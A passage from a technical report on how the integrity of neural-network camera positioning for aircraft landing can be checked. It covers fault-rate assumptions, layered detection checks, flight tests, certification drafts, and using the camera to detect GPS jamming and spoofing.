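Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no tools existed to guarantee the integrity of a position from a machine-learning method. Bruvik and colleagues address part of this problem by making no assumptions about the network's design. They need only its corner positions and uncertainties, and they count any error outside the predicted bell curve as a fault. The guarantee depends on how often such faults occur. Years of monitoring provide these rates for satellites, but nobody has comparable data for networks that locate runway corners, and the fault rate of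 10⁻⁴ in the simulation is an assumption.

The next table repeats the along-track calculation at 2 km, without inertial angles, for other fault probabilities.

| Fault probability per corner | Faults the test may miss | λ | Along-track bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 12.5% | 5.9 | 630 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2% | 7.0 | 730 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 8.0 | 830 m |
| More than 1.3 in 1,000 | – | – | No bound |

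A hundredfold error in the fault rate changes the bound by only about a third. But above 1.3 faults per 1,000 images, the chance that two corners fail together exceeds the whole permitted risk, and the method can't produce a bound. A network's fault rate could easily exceed that limit in unfamiliar conditions, such as the fog in which the Airbus network failed on several images of a single approach.

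Engineers would need about 30,000 independent images without a fault to show with 95% confidence that a corner's fault rate is below 1 in 10,000. They could collect these images in clear weather, but the rate would then apply only to conditions like those in the images.

The assumption that corners fail independently matters even more. If it holds, two of the four corners fail together with probability 6 × 10⁻⁸, less than 1% of the permitted risk. But the mistake that Valentin and colleagues saw in practice, a far edge placed 184 m too close, moved two corners at once. If only one fault in 40 affected both corners of an edge, such double faults would have a probability of 10⁻⁵, equal to the entire permitted risk. Engineers therefore have to measure how often corners fail together as well as how often each one fails.

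The period that the risk covers also needs defining. Aviation requirements usually limit the risk per approach or per hour, whereas the simulation applies its limit of 10⁻⁵ to a single image. A minute of video at 30 images a second contains 1,800 images. If their errors were independent, the risk over that minute would be 1.8%. Successive images are similar, so the true risk is lower, but nobody has measured by how much. Tightening the limit to 10⁻⁷ per image would raise the along-track bound only from 730 m to about 900 m. Double faults would then account for 60% of the allowed risk, even if the corners failed independently.

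A Kalman filter that combines successive images would reduce the noise. In their 2024 study of pose uncertainty, Valentin and colleagues halved the standard deviations this way in one simulated approach, and the uncertainties stayed calibrated. They warn that the filter assumes that errors are independent from one time step to the next, which is usually false for a camera. They suggest using only images far enough apart or a filter designed for correlated noise. A filter wouldn't necessarily reduce the larger, fault-related part of the bound, because the network may misread the same corner in every image.

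### Errors in the linear approximation

The derivation assumes that corner positions change in proportion to changes in the pose. This is accurate for errors of a few metres, but the bounds at 2 km are hundreds of metres. If the network places a near corner 78 pixels too far outward, the runway looks closer. With exact perspective geometry, the solver then puts the aircraft about 590 m too close, and the residual is 7, which the test misses about 1% of the time. The software calculates the slopes at the estimated position and gets a bound of about 550 m, so the true error exceeds the bound even without noise.

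If the error makes the aircraft appear farther from the runway than it is, the bound calculated at the estimated position is larger than necessary. The approximation is therefore unsafe mainly when the aircraft appears closer than it is. More keypoints or an accurate orientation would reduce the problem by keeping undetected errors small.

The solver can also return the wrong pose when the corners are right. If its starting guess is poor, it may stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Zhu and colleagues showed this in a simulation of a camera that saw five points, with no measurement error and no misidentified points. They warn that the residuals of such a solution can be almost as small as those of the correct one, so a residual test may not reveal it. The protection level doesn't cover this error either, because it assumes the solver started reasonably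 close to the truth. A position from GPS or the previous image would usually be close enough.

Zhu and colleagues add that imperfect camera calibration leaves a constant error in every measurement, which a monitor usually can't ignore. The noise in the protection-level formula has a mean of zero, so the designer would have to add an allowance for this error.

### Testing the bound

All the published results come from simulated corner positions with random noise, without using a network or images. Bruvik and colleagues plan to validate the method on real runway images from LARD and to estimate the fault probability from the network's actual failures. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes a wider shortage of suitable data, with studies of camera-based landing typically relying on proprietary images or a single simulator and rarely detailing which conditions their images cover.

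A simulator can at least check the derivation. *PASS* (2026) describes one for developing landing monitors. It provides the exact runway geometry and the aircraft's true position and orientation for each image, and lets the user choose the network and error bound. Engineers could shift a near corner in the worst direction until the residual reached 7 and repeat this in 10,000 images with different noise. The test should miss about 125 of these faults or slightly fewer, and the true error should almost never exceed the bound. A higher count would reveal problems such as an inaccurate linear approximation.

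Such a test can't measure the fault rate, because the engineers choose the faults. They can measure how often the network's corners are wrong, and how often several are wrong together, only by running it on real images with an independent record of the aircraft's position.

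## Landing systems that check the camera at several stages

The corner test and the protection level concern only the camera system. A complete landing design also has other navigation sources and can check the camera's output several times before it affects the flight controls. Durand and colleagues describe such a design, which they call notional. They developed it at Xwing, a San Francisco company that was seeking FAA certification for an autonomous cargo aircraft. In their design, the camera, the instrument landing system (ILS) and GPS each provide guidance to the runway.

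### One wrong detection, stage by stage

Take again the airport with two parallel runways of the same size, 200 m apart. The aircraft is correctly lined up with the left one, but the network marks the corners of the right one. The detection then passes through these stages:

1. **Confidence score.** The software discards detections with a score below 0.7. This can remove a vague shape in haze, but a real runway in clear view would probably score well even if it is the wrong one.
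2. **Geometric check.** A health monitor checks whether the four corners are consistent. It can reject a badly misplaced corner, but the right-hand runway passes because its shape is correct.
3. **Jump check.** A conventional tracker follows the corners from frame to frame, and the health monitor looks for large jumps in the estimated position. It would notice if the network switched runways during the approach, but not if the network had marked the wrong one from the start.
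4. **Runway identity.** The health monitor also checks whether this is the expected runway. To distinguish two identical runways, it needs more information, such as a rough position or the number painted on the runway.
5. **Comparison with other sources.** The ILS and the combined GPS and inertial solution both put the aircraft on the left runway's centreline. The camera puts it 200 m to the side, so the system can reject the camera by majority.
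6. **Mission and vehicle managers.** A mission manager could reject a runway that is not in the flight plan. A vehicle manager could limit the bank angle, which would keep the aircraft flying safely but wouldn't stop it from turning gently towards the wrong runway.

Durand and colleagues give a threshold only for the confidence score. They don't list the managers' tests, so the examples in the last step are only possibilities. They also don't say what the system does when all three navigation sources differ, or when only two are available and those two differ.

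Their requirement is that the network miss the runway in at most one of 10,000 approaches. If the network finds no runway, the aircraft can continue with its other sources. A wrong runway is more dangerous because it produces a plausible position. The same hazard analysis allows an erroneous latitude only once in ten million approaches, so the later stages have to catch enough of the network's errors to meet that limit.

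The researchers stopped their estimation algorithm early, at a failure rate of 5.8 in 1,000 approaches, to show what a developer does when a network falls short. One remedy they suggest is to activate the detector only within two nautical miles (3.7 km) of the runway. This adds another stage, but the aircraft then needs another source of distance data to determine when to activate the camera.

### The Daedalean flights in Florida

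The Swiss company Daedalean flew a comparable system during a year-long project with the FAA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system and the flights. One goal was to find out whether a camera could back up GPS during an outage, spoofing or a loss of integrity. The system is designed to guide small aircraft between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, in daylight and with visibility of at least 4 km.

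A camera takes six images a second. One network finds the runways, and a conventional tracker displays a runway only after several detections. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, a second network processes a 128-by-128-pixel crop of the image. It estimates six quantities, including the point where the runway's edges would meet in the distance. Daedalean chose these instead of the runway's four corners because trees can hide a corner and a small error in a corner's position can cause a large error in altitude.

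Six quantities determine the six numbers of the pose exactly, which leaves no residual to test, so the system relies on predicted uncertainty instead. Four versions of the second network process each crop, and the software combines their predicted uncertainties with the disagreement among their estimates. A Kalman filter then smooths the position over time.

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 carried the system on two flights with FAA observers on board. The summary lists eighteen approaches, but the appendix includes plots for twenty.

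| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| First approach, at midday, to a runway in the training data | Guidance from about 1.9 nautical miles, within 0.3° of GPS for most of the approach |
| Deliberate sharp turns | Lost the runway, then found it again after a few seconds |
| Unfamiliar runway with a parallel one in view | Worked on two approaches and gave no guidance on two |
| Cruise between airports | Briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway |
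| Unfamiliar runway in severe sun glare | Worked, but distance and height were slightly too low on the first approach |
| Repeated approaches around sunset | Guidance began later as the light faded, but always more than one nautical mile out |
| Final landing in low light | Did not engage |

The FAA pilots reported that they could still see the runway in the evening when the system couldn't detect it.

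The flights give only a rough measure of accuracy. Daedalean's best reference was GPS, to which it assigned an uncertainty of 10 m. The system measures the glide path from a point 1 km beyond the start of the runway, so one nautical mile out, a difference of 0.3° corresponds to about 15 m in height. The comparison can show that the guidance was reasonable, but it can't confirm an accuracy of a few metres.

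Balduzzi and colleagues traced the low distance and height readings to a wrong runway width in the database. In a single image, a narrow runway nearby looks like a wide one farther away, so the software uses the stored width to set the scale. If the database gave 30 m for a runway 32 m wide, every distance would be about 6% too small. On a 3° path two nautical miles out, the aircraft would appear 230 m too close and 12 m too low. Because distance and height would shrink in the same proportion, the path angle would hardly change. The error would therefore show up in a comparison with the GPS distance but not in one with the ILS glide path.

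When the parallel runway confused the system, the predicted uncertainty became very high and the system withheld its guidance. This is evidence that a stage based on uncertainty can work in flight. However, the network had detected several runways on those approaches, and a single wrong runway in clear view might not raise the uncertainty as much.

Daedalean had designed three checks for unusual inputs but disabled them for the test flights because they weren't finished. The first uses a rough position from satellite and inertial sensors to confirm that the aircraft is within its operating limits and that a runway could be in view. The second tests image properties such as brightness and sharpness, and the third checks for unusually high predicted uncertainty. The position check would have easily rejected the river because it was between airports.

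GPS helped with the initial choice of runway, but the system did not use it to check the camera during the approach; engineers compared the two afterwards. Balduzzi and colleagues do not describe any approach with GPS switched off or deliberately falsified. The flights therefore support the claim that the camera can provide guidance in good conditions, but they did not test the full sequence of losing GPS, finding the right runway and landing with the camera.

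### Airbus's Vision Landing Application

Airbus is developing a camera system for airliners with a similar purpose. Its *Computer vision automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026) presents the Vision Landing Application, which analyses runway features in real time. The company wants an "additional and independent positioning source" that could bring automatic landing to airports without advanced ground equipment. It also wants the system to support landings where satellite navigation is unavailable. The work is still in the research phase and far from commercial certification.

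The application builds on several demonstrators. ATTOL, launched in 2018, explored whether an aircraft could taxi, take off and land using image recognition without ground-based signals. DragonFly, launched in 2020, extended the work to emergencies, bad weather and late changes of runway. Optimate followed in 2023 and is due to end with an automated gate-to-gate mission on an A350 test aircraft.

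In *Airbus's edge-AI vision could help pilots land jets without ground assistance*, Wormald interviews Matthieu Gallas, who leads autonomy work at Airbus's research subsidiary. Gallas says the system combines several types of camera with satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Lidar could help check the camera when satellite positioning is unavailable. But neither the interview nor Airbus's own account explains how the system compares these sources, how large a difference it tolerates or which source it uses when they disagree.

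Those details determine whether the camera is independent. If software uses GPS to choose the runway or to correct the position estimated from the camera, a GPS error can also affect that estimate. In the Airbus system of Klushyn and colleagues, a filter merges the camera's position estimate with the other sources, so an independent check would have to use the estimate from before the merge.

### A backup that loses its own checks

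When GPS fails and the camera takes over, the aircraft also loses several of its checks on the camera, or has to rely on weaker ones:

| Check | Without GPS |
|---|---|
| Confidence, image quality, corner geometry and jumps | Still works |
| Expected runway and operating limits | May need a rough position from another source |
| Comparison with the ILS | Works only where the runway has one |
| Comparison with GPS and inertial position | Only the inertial part remains, and its error grows |

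The camera is most useful at runways without an ILS. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* gives the ability to land without relying on navigation equipment at every airport as a reason for developing it. If GPS fails on the way to a runway without an ILS, the camera has neither of its two main outside checks, ILS and GPS.

The inertial system can fill the gap for a while. If its position drifts by one nautical mile an hour, the error is about 31 m after a minute and 200 m after six and a half minutes, at which point the system could no longer distinguish the two parallel runways. After 20 minutes, the error would be about 620 m, but the system could still reject a river several kilometres from the airport.

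It therefore matters when GPS fails. Daedalean's recorded approaches lasted about 90 seconds each. If GPS fails at the start of such an approach, the inertial drift by the end is less than 50 m, and the aircraft could already have compared the camera with GPS. That comparison could have exposed a twisted camera mount or the wrong runway, so the main remaining danger is a fault that appears after it. A designer could allow the camera to take over only if its output had recently matched GPS. An aircraft that lost GPS an hour earlier would need a different rule, such as requiring a pilot to confirm the runway.

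Daedalean's display makes that confirmation fairly easy by drawing the detected runway's outline over the camera image. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the calculated pose is correct if the outline fits the runway and the database is right. The pilot still has to recognise the intended runway, and this check isn't available in the project's second use case, a fully autonomous aircraft.

A false GPS position can be worse than none, because a monitor that gives more weight to spoofed GPS than to the camera will reject the camera's correct estimate.

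### Do the stages multiply safety?

If several checks each miss a tenth of wrong detections, their miss rates can be multiplied only if the checks fail independently. In that case, three checks together would miss one wrong detection in 1,000, and four would miss one in 10,000.

This example assumes that the network marks the wrong runway or misplaces the right one once in 10,000 approaches. Three checks, on confidence, geometry and jumps, use only the image, and a fourth compares the camera with GPS. Each of the four checks misses 10% of the errors. In the shared-cause case, 8% of the errors pass all three image checks, as could happen if the network marks a parallel runway of the right shape. The image checks fail independently on the other 92%, where each misses about 2.2%, which keeps each check's overall miss rate at 10%.

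| Checks | Errors missed | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Three image checks, independent | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million approaches |
| Three image checks, shared cause | 8% | 1 in 125,000 |
| Image checks and GPS, independent | 0.01% | 1 in 100 million |
| Image checks and GPS, shared cause | 0.8% | 1 in 1.25 million |

The shared cause makes the result 80 times worse in both cases. Only the calculations that treat the checks as independent meet the limit of one erroneous latitude in ten million approaches. Testing each check separately would not reveal the shared cause, because each check misses 10% of errors either way. Engineers have to run all the checks on the same errors and count how many errors go undetected by every check.

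When checks are good at finding different errors, together they can miss fewer than multiplying their miss rates would predict. GPS might miss many errors of 3 m but almost none of 200 m. If it missed only one in 1,000 of the parallel-runway errors, the four checks together would miss about 0.008% of all errors, slightly less than if the checks were independent. A sensor other than the camera that catches what the image checks miss is therefore more useful than another image check with the same average miss rate.

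Copies of the same equipment are especially likely to fail from a shared cause. Daedalean's four networks have the same design and differ mainly in their random starting values, and Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a developer must justify the assumption that such networks have no failure modes in common. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that aligns the aircraft with the runway's centreline after touchdown, using three cameras, each connected to its own input filter and network. Darkness affects all three cameras at once, and in the paper's tests, the average squared error of a network trained on all conditions was four to six times as large at night as in the morning, in the afternoon or under overcast skies.

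The input filters could reject the night images, but the aircraft might then have no guidance. Paul and colleagues classify both misleading output from the combined units and the loss of output from all of them as catastrophic. Rejecting a bad image therefore makes the aircraft safer only if it has another source of guidance.

Additional stages also reject more correct detections. If four independent checks each reject correct camera output on 1% of approaches, together they reject it on about 4%. The aircraft can usually continue without the camera if GPS is working, but when the camera is the backup, a rejection may force the crew to break off the approach.

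### What the certification guidance asks for

Neither the FAA nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has finished its rules for such systems. The principles of the FAA's roadmap for AI safety include using existing regulation as far as possible and distinguishing "learned" AI from "learning" AI (FAA, 2024). A learned model stays fixed in operation, as the landing networks here do. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that the roadmap sets no dates for milestones. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring.

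EASA has gone further towards a formal framework with NPA 2025-07, a proposal that sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, the agency opened it for three months of consultation and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. In a discussion paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, including robustness tests and performance monitoring. Performance monitoring can mean a check during each flight or a later analysis of fleet data, but only a check in flight can reject a bad detection before landing.

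The joint standard from the industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, known as ARP6983 and ED-324, is also unfinished. In August 2025, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

The 2025 outline focuses on how developers specify, train and verify a model, and doesn't require run-time monitoring. A monitor without machine learning would come under the existing software and hardware standards. The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and only up to assurance level C, which corresponds to a "major" failure. Levels B and A are for hazardous and catastrophic failures.

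Durand and colleagues' runway detector is at level C, as one small part of a system with other sources and checks. Paul and colleagues' alignment system is at level A, which is outside the draft standard's scope. If GPS has failed and the runway has no ILS, a wrong position from a backup camera could lead directly to a crash, so the safety assessment might require a higher level for that camera than the draft standard covers.

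## Using the camera to check satellite navigation

Most designs so far use GPS to help check the camera. A designer can also use the camera to detect a false satellite position. This has become more important as interference with satellite signals has spread.

### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite signals are weak by the time they reach an aircraft, so a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. Jamming blocks the signals, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals that cause the receiver to calculate a plausible but false position.

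The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body for airlines, rates spoofing as a greater safety risk than jamming in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). This is because crews usually notice jamming at once, while spoofing sometimes triggers no cockpit warning.

RAIM may not detect spoofing, because a spoofer that imitates every satellite can make all the measurements fit one false position. The corner test has the same weakness when the network marks all four corners of the wrong runway.

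Aircraft in IATA's data-sharing programme recorded 39.9 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures cover lost signals, so they mostly exclude spoofing, which IATA is still developing a way to record.

The best available figures on spoofing come from incident reports. IATA (2026) counted 193% more spoofing reports in 2025 than in 2023, and 67% more jamming reports. Recorded signal losses rose by only 43% over the same period, so some of the growth in reports may reflect greater awareness. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) lists 10,497 spoofing reports between January 2023 and September 2024, or 0.21 per 1,000 flights.

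Interference with satellite navigation has also spread beyond the areas around conflict zones. IATA and ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* describes a significant increase since September 2025 over Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean.

### Landmarks as extra satellites

A receiver needs at least five satellites for RAIM, but in a mountain valley it may pick up only four. In *Vision-Aided RAIM*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2015) make up the shortage by treating landmarks near the runway as extra satellites whose distances come from a camera image.

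A camera measures angles, so the software has to calculate the distances. If two landmarks are a known distance *d* apart, and the lines of sight to them form an angle θ, the cosine rule relates their distances from the aircraft, m₁ and m₂:

m₁² + m₂² − 2m₁m₂ cos θ = d²

Three landmarks form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown distances. The method doesn't need the camera's orientation, because turning the camera doesn't change the angles between landmarks.

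After linearising the equations, Fu and colleagues combine the satellite measurements z_G and the landmark measurements z_V in one list:

z = Hx + ε + b, where z = (z_G, z_V)

Here x contains the aircraft's three position coordinates and the receiver's clock error. The matrix H relates small changes in x to the measurements, ε is the noise, and b is the fault, if there is one. The software then applies RAIM's residual test to the whole list:

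S = rᵀΣ⁻¹r

where r contains the residuals and Σ holds the variances and correlations of the noise. With *N* measurements, the test has *N* − 4 degrees of freedom. Four satellites alone leave none, but three landmarks add three.

The calculated distance to the landmarks is very sensitive to survey errors. In the simulation, the landmarks are about 173 m apart and the approach starts about 8 km away. An error of 10 cm in the spacing, or only 0.06%, makes the calculated distance wrong by about 4.6 m. The method therefore calibrates the camera at the start of the approach, when the aircraft is high enough to receive more satellites and ordinary RAIM can check the GPS position. In the simulation, calibration reduced the average distance error from as much as 4.7 m to less than 1 m.

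Fu and colleagues simulated 100,000 approaches to Linzhi, a Chinese airport surrounded by mountains, and added a constant error to the measured distance to one randomly chosen satellite.

| Measure | GPS alone | With landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m faults detected | 84.3% | 97.5% |
| Smallest fault detected 99% of the time | 96 m | 75 m |
| Horizontal protection level | 41 m | 12–26 m |
| Vertical protection level | 56 m | 22–40 m |
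| Vertical error, 95% of the time | 5.2 m | 4.3 m |

The landmarks reduce the share of 50 m faults that are missed from about one in six to one in 40. With sharp enough images, the vertical protection level also falls below the 35 m limit for LPV-200, but the 4.3 m vertical error still slightly exceeds that operation's 4 m accuracy requirement.

Fu and colleagues simulated the landmarks' image positions, with random errors of one to four pixels, instead of using a neural network to detect landmarks in images. The results therefore don't include the mistakes a network might make, such as confusing two landmarks. They did simulate a fault in one landmark's detected position and found that the combined test could detect it, but they left the protection level for such faults to future work.

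They also assume that at most one satellite is faulty. This is reasonable for equipment failures, since they put the probability of simultaneous failures below one in ten million, but a spoofer can falsify the signals from all the satellites at once. Only the landmark measurements would then disagree with the satellite signals, and they provide little information about sideways position because the landmarks all lie in nearly the same direction. At 2 km, moving the aircraft 50 m sideways changes the differences between the landmark distances by only about 4 m.

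The calibration can also let spoofing go undetected. If spoofing starts before the approach and passes the RAIM check, the software treats the difference between GPS and the camera as a survey error and corrects the camera to match GPS. A camera used to detect spoofing should use landmarks surveyed accurately enough to need no correction from GPS.

### The C2Land landings

The German project C2Land tested a camera system in flight. TU Braunschweig's *Safe landings without navigation aids on the ground* (2019) describes automatic landings by a modified Diamond DA42, a small twin-engined aircraft, at Wiener Neustadt in Austria. Satellite navigation provided the primary position, and the camera system monitored it.

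The project focused on the last 200 feet (61 m) of the descent. TU Braunschweig explains that satellite navigation is generally accurate enough for landing, but that nobody can verify the position at that height without complex ground equipment. Autopilots that use satellite guidance therefore hand over to the pilot at 200 feet.

The aircraft first landed automatically in November 2016, without a camera, using satellite navigation with corrections from a ground station. According to AIN's *Automatic Landing Tested in DA42* (2019), its first automatic landing with vision-assisted navigation was on 21 May 2019. The Technical University of Munich, which developed the flight controls, added the camera because it believed regulators would not certify automatic landing based on satellite guidance alone.

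One camera works in visible light and another in infrared. The software processes the images in these steps:

1. It converts the image to greyscale and then to black and white.
2. It extracts edges and keeps the straight ones.
3. It identifies the runway's sides, threshold and centreline among them.
4. It calculates the aircraft's position from the perspective of these lines.

TU Braunschweig chose lines because they are easier to find at long range than corners. Tracking algorithms bridge short periods when the runway disappears from view.

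This is conventional image processing. The institute prefers algorithms that authorities could certify under current standards. It has also trained neural networks to detect runways, but it doesn't mention using one in its account of the landings. The Airbus system of Klushyn and colleagues uses a neural network, but they did not test whether its output could reveal a false satellite position.

The Braunschweig team also recorded images on a larger research aircraft and processed them after the flights. In one study summarised in GPS World's *Research Roundup*, the researchers blended the visible and infrared images before looking for the runway, and found it throughout the final approach in data from two flight campaigns. Blending makes the runway easier to find, but it yields a single position. With a separate position from each camera, the software could have compared the cameras with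 each other.

The 2019 release doesn't report position errors or false-alarm rates, or mention a landing with a false satellite signal. The landings therefore show that the equipment can work together in flight, but they don't measure how well the camera detects GPS faults.

The camera also partly depends on GPS. According to Vision Systems Design's *Dual-camera vision system designed to allow automatic landings at small airfields*, the system synchronises its images using time from the satellites. If spoofing shifted that time by 0.1 seconds while the aircraft was flying at 40 m/s, the system would match each image with a satellite position 4 m too far forward or back. An independent clock on board would avoid this.

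It is also unclear whether the camera was used only for monitoring or also to calculate the aircraft's position. TU Braunschweig describes it as a check on the satellite position, but also mentions algorithms that merge the sources into a single position. If the monitor compares the camera's position with one that already combines GPS and camera data, it may miss a GPS error that grows slowly.

### A slow drift to one side

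Suppose that a spoofer moves an aircraft's GPS position to the right by 0.2 m every second during an approach. The aircraft combines GPS and inertial data in a Kalman filter. Each second, the filter predicts the position from the inertial sensors, compares it with GPS and moves its estimate 20% of the way towards the GPS reading. GPS noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 m. Leaving out the noise, the errors develop like this:

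| Time since the drift began | GPS error | Filter error | Difference between GPS and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2.0 m | 1.3 m | 0.9 m |
| 20 s | 4.0 m | 3.2 m | 1.0 m |
| 30 s | 6.0 m | 5.2 m | 1.0 m |
| 60 s | 12.0 m | 11.2 m | 1.0 m |

The drift adds no more than 1 m to the difference between the GPS position and the filter's position, because the filter follows GPS to the right. Normal noise gives this difference a standard deviation of about 1.7 m, so a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% raises an alarm only when the difference reaches 5.5 m. The drift raises the alarm rate from 0.1% to about 0.4% of updates, which is hard to distinguish from chance. If the GPS position had jumped by 12 m, the difference would have been seven standard deviations and the test would have detected it immediately.

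The autopilot keeps the filter's position estimate on the centreline, so after a minute the aircraft is actually 11.2 m to the left. A camera with the runway in view measures this offset. If the camera's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 m and it has been running from the start, comparing its measurements with the filter's estimate would typically raise an alarm after about half a minute, when the offset reaches 5.4 m.

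The outcome is worse if the runway comes into view only after a minute. By then the filter has absorbed the drift, but it still calculates a standard deviation of only 0.7 m for its position estimate. The camera's correct reading differs from that estimate by almost seven standard deviations, so a filter designed to reject outliers will reject the camera reading and keep following GPS.

If the filter accepts both GPS and the camera and gives them equal weight, its estimate settles roughly halfway between them, and the aircraft still flies about 6 m to the left. That error grows as the drift continues.

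Many filters also estimate velocity errors in the inertial system. Such a filter can wrongly attribute the steady drift to an inertial velocity error of 0.2 m/s and correct for it. The difference in the last column then shrinks towards zero. If the crew later switches GPS off, the false correction remains, and the position error grows by another 12 m in the next minute.

An inertial estimate that GPS doesn't correct can expose the drift, but only for a while. Suppose that the aircraft starts a separate inertial calculation just before the drift begins, with a velocity error of up to 0.05 m/s and an acceleration error of up to 0.001 m/s². After *t* seconds, its position error is at most

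E(t) = 0.05t + 0.0005t²

The monitor allows another 5 m for GPS noise.

| Time since the start | GPS drift | Inertial error bound | Difference that normal errors can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2 m | 0.6 m | 5.6 m |
| 30 s | 6 m | 2.0 m | 7.0 m |
| 60 s | 12 m | 4.8 m | 9.8 m |
| 120 s | 24 m | 13 m | 18 m |
| 300 s | 60 m | 60 m | 65 m |

The drift exceeds the allowance in the last column only between about 40 and 260 seconds. Before that, GPS noise can hide it, and afterwards the inertial error can hide it. A drift of 0.1 m/s would stay within the allowance the whole time.

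During those few minutes, the inertial estimate can also show whether GPS or the camera is wrong. After a minute, it lies within 4.8 m of the true position, so it can agree with the camera but not with a GPS reading that is 12 m off. It would support GPS instead if the camera were slowly slipping on its mount. But the inertial calculation must start before the GPS drift does. If the aircraft starts it later and takes the initial velocity from GPS, the inertial estimate drifts along with the false signal. One solution is to run several calculations with staggered starting times.

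Integrity methods for Kalman filters offer two related remedies. ESA's *GNSS/non-GNSS Sensor Fusion for Resilience* (2021) describes a method that solves for all the positions in a time window together, so that a test can use the accumulated drift. According to the slides, this takes too much computation to be practical. In the second method, solution separation, the aircraft computes additional solutions that each leave out some measurements. *Kalman Filter-Based RAIM for Reliable Aircraft Positioning with GPS and NavIC Constellations* describes a version that leaves out one satellite. That wouldn't help if all the satellite signals were false, but a designer could extend the method by maintaining one solution that never uses GPS.

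### Which source should prevail

In a 2026 design published by Inside GNSS, researchers from the French company Safran and the civil aviation school ENAC run two navigation systems in parallel. The main one uses satellites, inertial sensors and a barometric altimeter. The other replaces the satellites with a camera and takes over only when the satellite service is formally declared unavailable. The article doesn't specify whether a neural network processes the images.

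The researchers have good reasons to use the camera as a backup rather than as part of the main system. Satellite navigation has decades of operating records, while nobody has reliable fault rates for cameras. Adding the camera to the main system would also introduce new ways for that system to fail, which could force the designer to set stricter requirements for the satellites. Using it as a backup relaxes those requirements, because the approach loses guidance only if both sources fail. The design can then tolerate a loss of satellite signals in one approach in 1,000 instead of one in 12,500, even though the researchers assume that weather blinds the camera on one approach in 20.

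The monitor must still detect camera faults when the camera takes over. The researchers assume 1.6 camera faults per 10,000 approaches and allow a total risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, including 4 × 10⁻⁸ for ordinary noise. That leaves 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for faults, so the monitor may miss one fault in 1,000. The article prints the fault allowance as 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which doesn't add up to the total when combined with the noise allowance and would allow only one miss in 10,000.

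This arrangement works well against jamming, because the loss of signal triggers the switch. But if a spoofed signal passes the satellite checks, the service stays available, so the main system continues to guide the aircraft and the camera's correct position goes unused. The two solutions are already separate, so the designer could easily add a comparison between them.

Comparing the camera with satellite navigation would sometimes raise false alarms. The design allows the camera's own fault detection to raise one on about 3% of approaches. If the comparison had the same rate and each alarm stopped the approach, the aircraft would lose guidance several hundred times as often as the permitted 8 in 100,000. To avoid this, the comparison would need a much higher threshold. It would then catch a spoofed position 50 m to the side but could miss one 5 m away.

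The C2Land researchers take the other position, at least for the last 200 feet. A radio transmitter can't change what the runway looks like, so an attack on GPS can't directly falsify the camera's evidence. The US Navy's camera-guided ship landings of October 2026 are evidence that an aircraft can use a camera without GNSS, but not that the camera can monitor GNSS, which requires it to recognise a false position while both are running.

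Without other evidence, the answer depends on how often each source fails. The reported spoofing rate of 0.21 per 1,000 flights is close to the assumed camera fault rate of 0.16 per 1,000 approaches. If either failure is equally likely to produce the observed disagreement, the probability that GPS is the wrong one is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.16), or about 57%. The result changes greatly with location:

| Spoofing rate on the route | Probability that GPS is wrong |
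|---|---|
| A tenth of the average | 12% |
| Average | 57% |
| Ten times the average | 93% |

These figures are rough because many crews may not report spoofing, much of it happens far from the runway, and the camera rate is an assumption. But they show why always giving the same source priority will be wrong on some routes.

GPS should take priority where interference is rare and the camera's position estimate is doubtful, for example in fog, at long range or at an airport unlike those in the network's training data. The camera should take priority if the runway is clearly visible, the crew or another sensor has confirmed that it is the right one, and a recent inertial estimate agrees with the camera's. The camera's estimate must also be free of GPS corrections. Even then, an error in the runway's surveyed position can make GPS and the camera disagree when neither has failed.

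When spoofing coincides with fog, neither rule helps. The crew can break off the approach and climb using inertial navigation or radio beacons, but they shouldn't count on GPS for the next attempt. In IATA's sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers exposed to interference needed more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. After that long, an inertial system that drifts by one nautical mile an hour would be off by more than 900 m. The crew would need an airport with an instrument landing system or weather clear enough to see the runway.

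## Traffic detection when camera, radio reports and radar disagree

Sensors can disagree about whether other traffic is present at all, a question that doesn't arise when a camera and GPS disagree about an aircraft's own position. For example, the neural network processing camera images may detect an aircraft ahead while the radio receives no position report from that direction. The network may have misclassified a bird as an aircraft, or the aircraft may be real and carry no transmitter.

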